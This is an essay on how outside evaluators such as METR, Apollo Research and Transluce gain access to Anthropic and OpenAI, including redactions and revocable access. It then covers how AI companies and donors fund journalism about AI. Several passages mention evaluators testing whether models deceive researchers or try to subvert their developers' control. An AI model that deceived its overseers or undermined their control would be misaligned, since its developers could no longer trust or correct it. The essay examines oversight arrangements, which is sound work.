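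Anthropic redacted far more from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked on the study at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used that right to remove most of METR's key evidence. It told METR that the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. This is a respectable reason, especially for people who think AI is already advancing too fast.

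Most of those eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced the narrower categories. How much of the evidence the new terms would have saved depends on how Anthropic interprets them, because much information about AI research is also about how a company builds its models.

Even so, access let METR make a finding that no outsider could have made. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic had shown it both. An evaluator with a $50 million grant but no access would have seen only the public one.

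### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with its own project. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let METR set its own priorities within that run. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".

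Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but it is a different service from telling the public whether OpenAI is safe.

The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing costs.

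Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask for redactions, and Transluce can say if these seriously affected its conclusions. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving OpenAI's researchers, it would report this to the committee but couldn't tell the public.

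OpenAI can also delay some findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September included time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers routinely give software companies time to fix a flaw before publishing it, because attackers could use the information. The same delay is harder to justify for a finding that attackers couldn't use, such as evidence that a company had ignored its own safety policy.

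| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | A separate project for each assessor |
| Redaction and delay | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories | OpenAI can request redactions and time for fixes; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Ending the access | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months, unless OpenAI extends them |
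| Payment | METR takes none | METR and Transluce take none |

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be finishing its report while OpenAI decides how much access to offer next.

Apollo's position shows how little an evaluator can do when the company controls access. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators needed the same access as an employee. The Hugging Face incident arose early in development, so a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it. Seven weeks after the paper, Apollo accepted four months of limited access, much less than it had asked for. That was probably sensible, because limited access is better than none, but more money wouldn't have got Apollo a better offer.

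### Staff who talk to evaluators

Evaluators learn a lot from conversations with employees, who know which records to ask for. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

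The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still tell it something confidential. Koch (2026), whose organisation supports AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of letting them do so. Even if OpenAI was right about all three, its remaining staff now have a strong reason to tell METR less than the rules permit.

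OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy bans retaliation against employees who raise issues and recognises their right to report to government agencies, such as the SEC. METR isn't a government agency, so this right doesn't obviously cover an employee who goes to METR.

OpenAI's new programme limits conversations with employees further. NPR reported that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

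Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the system's logs. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and faulty memories, but it also lets the company decide whether some evidence against it is published. An evaluator funded by a levy would face the same restriction unless the levy law removed it.

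### "Independence by permission"

Social media research offers a precedent for separating money from access. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to work with 17 outside academics on how its platforms affected voters. Meta paid the costs of the research, but the academics took no money from the company. The lead academics had the final say over their papers, which Meta could review only for privacy and legal problems. The researchers also registered their plans in advance, so Meta couldn't easily suppress an unwelcome result.

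This was a good arrangement by the standards of the funding debate. The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In a 2023 *Science* article titled "Independence by permission," he praised the studies as rigorous and said they had earned trust, but concluded that the project shouldn't be a model for future work with companies.

The academics were free to write what they liked, but Wagner's main objection was that they depended on Meta to know what they could study. Meta's staff handled the raw data and understood the complicated systems that produced it. An outsider can't request a dataset without knowing that it exists, and Meta had no clear incentive to volunteer everything.

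One of the experiments compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm arranges, with one that showed the newest posts first. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election to reduce the spread of unreliable news. For part of the experiment, the usual feed therefore contained less unreliable news than normal. Meta had good reasons for the changes, and nothing suggests that it made them to influence the study, but it could alter what the academics were measuring during the experiment.

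An AI company has at least as much control over access as Meta had. It decides which copy of a model an evaluator tests, how much computing power the evaluator can use and which logs to keep. Embedded evaluators should do better than the academics who worked with Meta because they can look around for themselves, but only if the company lets them go beyond a list of approved records and people.

### Is access that a company can revoke any use?

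Gyges, who criticised METR's social ties to AI company staff, also argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. A check is supposed to work even when the company doesn't want it to. If Anthropic can end the access, METR can examine it only as long as Anthropic is content with the results.

Defenders reply that expelling METR would hurt Anthropic. The company has publicly promised to admit embedded evaluators, and customers, officials and its own staff would want to know why it had stopped. METR's published findings would add to the harm, because a company that expelled an evaluator soon after a critical report would seem to confirm the report.

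Anthropic's record so far supports the defenders, because METR has evidently kept its access despite criticizing the company. In May METR published its finding that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate. Three months later Anthropic let METR's staff in for the eleven-week study, and in October it widened their access. METR then said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

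But all of those reports also agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, and none of them stopped a release. A finding that kept a profitable model off the market for six months would be a much harder test of Anthropic's willingness to tolerate independent scrutiny.

OpenAI's record shows the limits of a public pledge. Altman promised employee-level access in September, but by November the company was offering something Transluce described as "not comparable." Journalists and researchers noticed, and OpenAI went ahead anyway. The pledge probably made it hard for OpenAI to offer nothing, but it didn't keep the company from offering less than it had promised. A company can also reduce access in steps too small to make the news, for instance by answering requests more slowly.

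In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers and reporters used to follow what was spreading on Facebook, despite protests about closing it shortly before an American election. Meta offered a replacement, but people had to apply to use it.

Gyges's conclusion is therefore too strong for ordinary findings but about right for the most important ones. Evaluators with revocable access can expose careless arguments and overconfident summaries, as METR has done, but that access is least reliable when a company has the most to lose.

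### Access by law

Сизов reported that Anthropic compared its programme to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but the comparison left out an important difference. American law entitles those examiners to inspect a bank's records, and the bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes a report. National banks also pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, so they supply the money without controlling access, which is the reverse of METR's position at Anthropic.

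Bank supervision also shows that access isn't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly.

A legal right of access can extend beyond government staff. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for private data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. A national regulator decides who qualifies, and the researchers must disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests. The platform can object that a request would endanger security or trade secrets, but it can't refuse just because it expects an unwelcome result. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

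An AI law could give licensed evaluators similar rights. It would have to include models that a company uses only internally, which Transluce can't write about and EU law may not fully cover. It would also need to protect employees who speak to a licensed evaluator, as existing laws protect those who speak to the SEC. Redaction would be the hardest part, because some details would help a rival or an attacker. An outside arbiter with the right security clearance could rule on disputed passages within a few weeks, so that neither the company nor the evaluator decided alone.

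Someone would still have to pay evaluators even if a law gave them a right of access. If the company chose and paid them, it could hire a lenient firm, give it full access, and still get few unwelcome findings, because the firm might not want to use that access to look for problems.

### Telling the two apart

Transluce's pilot could soon provide part of the answer. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and the public a redacted version. If the committee let an independent reader compare the two and describe the difference, outsiders would learn how much OpenAI's control over publication had changed the public version, but not what Transluce had decided to leave out of the full report.

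To measure that, researchers could give evaluators models with planted faults and vary separately who pays them and whether the developer controls their future access. An outside body would choose all the evaluators and give them the same access during the test. The developer would pay for half of the assessments and a neutral fund for the rest. In each half, some evaluators would be guaranteed a place on a later project inside the company, while the developer would decide whether to invite the others after reading their reports. The later project would have to be unpaid, so that it isn't another fee, but still valuable to the evaluators, such as a chance to study an unreleased model.

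| Assessments of faulty models | Future access guaranteed | Developer decides on future access |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | 40 | 40 |
| A neutral fund pays | 40 | 40 |

If evaluators with guaranteed access found 80% of the faults and those without it found 60%, regardless of who paid them, access would matter more than money, and legislators should guarantee it before they debate a levy. If the results instead differed by who paid the evaluators, METR would be right to put so much effort into refusing company money. Both could matter, and evaluators who depended on the developer for both their fee and their next invitation might miss the most faults.

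## Journalists who cover AI companies

Reporters can examine a company without its permission, and they can uncover practices that no test of its models would reveal. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI soon dropped the terms.

Unlike most evaluators, a reporter signs no contract that lets the company remove passages or delay publication. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, promises in its *Editorial standards and ethics* to put criticisms to a company and report its answer fairly, but rules out sending drafts to the people it quotes. METR, by contrast, exchanged drafts with Anthropic before publishing its review. American courts almost never block a story in advance, and a prominent company that sues for libel there generally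 has to prove that the reporter knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

Reporters give up inside access in exchange for this freedom. They depend on documents and on people willing to talk, and a company can punish a critical outlet by refusing interviews. The company can also frighten its staff, and an OpenAI employee who now hesitates to speak to METR has even more reason to hesitate before calling a newspaper.

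Newsrooms have had much longer than evaluators to work out how to keep funders from influencing their findings. At a traditional newspaper, one department sells advertising and another decides what to print, while at a small evaluator the director who raises the money may also approve the report. But newspapers separated these departments when they had thousands of advertisers, and the AI money they now receive comes from a few companies and donors.

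### What AI companies pay news organisations

Most of the money AI companies pay news publishers is for licences, which let the companies train models on a publisher's articles or use the articles in a chatbot's answers. OpenAI signed a licence deal with the Associated Press in July 2023 and later with the Financial Times, News Corp, The Atlantic, Vox Media, the Guardian and the Washington Post, among others. Microsoft pays publishers including Reuters and Hearst for news in its Copilot assistant. Publishers rarely disclose the price, so the two licence figures below come from reports in the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns.

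| Who pays | Who receives it | When agreed or announced | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project, which funds local nonprofit news | July 2023 | $5 million, plus up to $5 million in credits for OpenAI's products |
| OpenAI | News Corp | May 2024 | Possibly more than $250 million over five years, including credits |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest Institute, which supports local news | October 2024 | Up to $10 million in cash and credits |
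| Amazon | New York Times | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| OpenAI | Lenfest Institute | September 2026 | $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits |

These sums are small for the largest publishers. Amazon's payment is less than 1% of the New York Times's revenue, and OpenAI's is about 0.5% of News Corp's. The payments are a larger share of profit, because licensing existing articles costs little. Even so, neither publisher would close if an AI company stopped paying, whereas many evaluators might close if they lost their main funder.

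Local newspapers are in a weaker position. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI is the only funder of the latest round of the Lenfest programme, which pays for fellows who help these newspapers use AI in their business. Half of the funding is product credits. A newspaper that uses them to build its archive search around OpenAI's models will find it expensive to switch when the credits run out, so it may come to depend on OpenAI as a supplier as well as a donor.

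Vox Media announced its OpenAI licence less than two weeks after Piper's first story. Its journalists' union said it had serious concerns and that management had given staff no warning. The lack of warning suggests that the firewall worked in at least one direction, since the people negotiating with OpenAI evidently didn't consult the people reporting on it. Vox kept publishing critical stories about OpenAI.

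Money can also push coverage the other way. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, so it could gain financially if the public came to see OpenAI as a thief. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, now pays the paper for a licence to use its content. Both ties give the paper a reason to be harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic. Its stories about OpenAI mention the lawsuit, but it is less obvious to readers why the Amazon licence matters to a story about Anthropic.

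### What advertisers' money does to coverage

No known study has measured whether AI licences or grants change what newsrooms publish. The closest evidence comes from advertising.

*Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2006) examined mutual fund recommendations between 1996 and 2002 in three American personal finance magazines, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. In all three magazines, but neither newspaper, a fund company's past advertising in the publication predicted favourable mentions of its funds, after allowing for the funds' returns and costs, the company's total spending on advertising and earlier mentions.

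One extra favourable mention of a fund was associated with new investment of up to about 15% of the fund's assets over the following year. Yet readers lost little, because the funds that the magazines would probably have recommended without the bias toward advertisers performed about equally well. When several products are about equally good, an editor can favour an advertiser without telling readers anything false.

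A bias towards not covering a story could do more harm. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), Beattie, Durante, Knight and Sen compared carmakers' advertising in American newspapers with the papers' coverage of safety recalls from 2000 to 2014. Readers want to know about faulty brakes and carmakers would rather they didn't, so a lack of reader interest is unlikely to explain low coverage. Newspapers ran fewer stories about recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Beattie and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that lower coverage led to more deaths on the road.

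They found that competition from other newspapers for readers reduced the bias, while competition from websites for advertising made it worse. The second result is worrying for AI coverage because if people read a chatbot's summary instead of visiting a news site, the publisher loses advertising and subscriptions and needs the AI company's licence fee more.

The size of the effect varies a lot, and it can be small. Jonathan Reuter, who co-wrote the mutual fund study, later compared wine ratings in Wine Spectator, which takes advertising, with those in Wine Advocate, which doesn't. Advertisers' wines scored just under one point higher in Wine Spectator, on a 100-point scale, than Wine Advocate's ratings would predict.

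A carmaker can pull next week's advertisement after a bad story, but an AI licence lasts for years. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp runs for five years, during which the publisher should be fairly safe. The pressure will be greatest as renewal approaches. Several of the early licences were reportedly for two or three years, so some publishers have probably faced this pressure already.

Researchers could adapt the recall study to AI. They would list events that most readers would want to know about, such as lawsuits and security failures at each AI company, and count how many each newspaper covered. Suppose a newspaper covered 60% of OpenAI's bad news before its licence and 45% afterwards. The paper might only have cut its technology desk, but if its coverage of Google's bad news stayed at 60% over the same period, the licence would be a likelier explanation. Publishers signed at different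 times and some never signed, so researchers would have a natural comparison group. They would still miss stories that nobody wrote.

### Reporters whose salaries come from donors

Donors now pay for a good deal of the reporting on AI as well. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, runs the largest specialist programme and has placed reporters at outlets including Time, Bloomberg and NBC News. Its fellows train for three months and then spend nine in a newsroom, according to the center's *Fellowship* page. Salaries range from $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows can earn up to $135,000.

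Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of it and Jaan Tallinn 8%. The two donors whose links to Anthropic drew attention to the evaluators therefore also provide nearly all the funding for the largest programme for AI reporters. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 gift from money he helps to distribute. He said Tarbell's reporters had interviewed him and made fewer factual errors than other journalists. The sum is trivial, but Hobbhahn runs an evaluator, and evaluators are among the people AI reporters ought to investigate.

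The arrangement became controversial in late 2025, after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. The company objected to who had paid the reporter, not to the reporting. One of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was also a Tarbell donor. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

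OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure. Readers should know when a reporter's salary comes partly from a group in the story, even if every fact is right. But the disclosure dealt with the Future of Life Institute, a smaller funder. By Manifund's count, it has given Tarbell $150,000, about 0.6% of Tarbell's total funding. Coefficient, which has links to Anthropic, mattered far more to the programme.

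The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made the broader case against the fellowships. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most common subjects. This is weak evidence of bias, because the review didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same newsrooms. The stories it treated as suspicious also included ones about deepfakes, data centres' energy use and chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, which many reporters would cover without help from donors.

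The Examiner's better argument was that donor funding can affect which newsroom jobs survive. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started. The Tarbell programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. If newsrooms keep cutting staff while donors keep paying for AI reporters, donors will influence how much coverage AI gets compared with subjects such as schools or courts, even if they never see a draft.

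Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that it kept "a strict firewall" and never directed assignments or angles. Crosson accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. Coefficient said it had no involvement in coverage decisions, and people at several host newsrooms said that their own editors supervised the fellows. Tani found that fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but thought editors should hesitate to take reporters paid by a group with a point of view when trust in the media was so low. (Semafor, which published Tani's article, had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow itself. Tani also asked an expert on media ethics for an opinion, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations and declined.)

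In October 2026 Tarbell extended its funding from individual reporters to whole news teams. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement. Tarbell plans to give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026). The first grants were $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a show that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR.

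Newton has told readers of his newsletter, Platformer, that his partner works at Anthropic. Transformer, another Tarbell project, has a policy that would stop a reporter whose spouse worked at an AI company from covering that company directly. *Machine Gods* can set its own rule, because Tarbell leaves editorial decisions to the people it funds. Donors who have no say in editorial decisions can't soften a story, but they also can't impose stricter ethics rules unless they make them a condition of the grant.

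NPR does at least employ a public editor to examine its journalism on behalf of its audience and raise such questions in public. The public editor devoted a column, *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (McBride, 2026), to the show. Several AI evaluators could copy this idea cheaply by sharing one public editor.

Other donors have similar conflicts. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that holds shares in Anthropic, funded a Guardian series on how AI is changing work and power. The Guardian didn't disclose the investment when the series began and added a note later, according to *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026), a Daily Caller News Foundation story republished by BizPac Review. Both outlets are conservative and unsympathetic to the Guardian. The Guardian defended the series by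 pointing to the firewall between its funders and its journalists, but that doesn't explain why the note was late.

Omidyar also pays freelance reporters directly. Omidyar Network (2026) named nine for the first half of the year, several of whom planned to investigate the power of AI companies. The advertisement, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered each of them $50,000 for six months, with one story expected each month. The reporters keep full editorial control, but a freelancer has no advertising department to deal with the donor for them. Someone who hopes for another residency might hesitate to investigate Omidyar's own investments.

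Donors don't all want the same coverage. The Pulitzer Center, which gives nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate AI, takes a very different view from Tarbell's funders. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), it accuses large technology companies of capturing the media through grants and promoting stories about human extinction. Its fellows will cover current issues such as surveillance and government use of AI. Readers who follow reporters from both programmes will probably learn about more kinds of harm than those who follow only one. But neither programme has an obvious reason to pay for a story showing that people's fears about AI are exaggerated.

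### Disclosure lines and donor policies

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, and Vox provides a good example. Its stories about OpenAI mention the licensing agreement. Its Future Perfect section, which is partly funded by a foundation, has also disclosed in stories that the foundation's main backer was an early investor in Anthropic. This is more useful than naming the foundation alone, because few readers could have made the connection to Anthropic themselves.

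Disclosure depends on somebody noticing the tie before publication. NBC and the Guardian both added their notes late, when many people had presumably already read the articles. A disclosure also can't appear on a story that an editor decided not to run, which is where the study of car recalls found the bias. The experiments on disclosure give little reason to expect most readers to adjust their trust by the right amount.

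Donor policies are meant to prevent funders from influencing coverage, rather than to report that influence. Under Transformer's policy, which is among the more detailed, funders can't choose, review or influence stories. Transformer also discloses the relationship when it reports on a funder, takes no advertising and bars its staff from owning shares in the companies they cover. Nonprofit newsrooms often adopt a shorter standard from the Institute for Nonprofit News. Proof News, for example, prints it on its *Donors* page beneath a list of funders that includes Omidyar.

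These policies apply only after the donor has chosen whom to fund. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile newsletter article about Tarbell's grants for individual stories, makes this point well. A panel judges the proposals and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree, so Tarbell affects which stories exist without editing them. It has similar influence through its fellowships, because it interviews applicants before any newsroom does and then trains the fellows for three months.

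Donors probably can't avoid this completely, since none of them can fund everyone. Tarbell reduces the problem by publishing its priorities, which include AI's potential benefits as well as investigations of frontier AI companies. It could go further by letting newsrooms choose their own fellows from all qualified applicants, or by giving grants for AI reporting in general and letting editors choose the subjects. Transformer's policy also has a smaller gap, because it requires staff to disclose romantic and financial ties but not friendships.

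### Readers and the public purse

Newsrooms funded by their readers have less to fear from AI companies or large donors. ProPublica, an American nonprofit that specialises in investigations, has more than 90,000 members and no shareholders or corporate owner. No member gives enough to influence a story by threatening to leave. But even ProPublica, one of the most successful examples, also relies on foundations and large gifts.

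A newsroom that depends on its readers for money has a reason to satisfy their preferences. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, compared the political language of American newspapers with the politics of people living where they circulated. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity for far less. A publication whose subscribers are afraid of AI may therefore lose money on reassuring stories, and the opposite may be true of one with subscribers in the technology industry. Reader revenue is also a poor way to pay for slow investigations of technical subjects, which cost a lot and may attract few subscribers.

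Canada's Online News Act of 2023 requires the largest technology platforms to compensate news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, and a separate nonprofit, the Canadian Journalism Collective, distributes the money largely according to how many hours each newsroom's journalists work. Google therefore can't use the money to reward a friendly newspaper or punish a hostile one. But the formula also ignores subject matter, so a similar charge on AI companies might pay for local sports coverage and no scrutiny of AI. A fund could reserve some of the money for reporting on AI, but its board would then have to choose the recipients, and people would again dispute how they were selected.

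Meta avoided paying under the law by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada from August 2023, and Canadian publishers lost their readers there. An AI company could try to avoid a levy in a similar way by removing news from its chatbot, so the levy would need to apply to the company's revenue whether or not it used any journalism.

State funding carries political risk. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) examined the front pages of Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. When a paper received more government advertising, it gave less space to government corruption. A one standard deviation increase in monthly advertising was associated with 0.23 fewer front pages of corruption coverage a month. Officials could decide which papers received the advertising, a power that a fixed formula or an independent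 board should take away.

A board can't protect a newsroom if legislators cut off its funding. The United States created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 partly to keep politicians from influencing the stations it funded. In July 2025, after President Trump accused NPR and the television network PBS of bias, Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already promised the corporation. The corporation then began to shut down. Fifteen months after the cut, NPR was one of the first two recipients of Tarbell's new grants.
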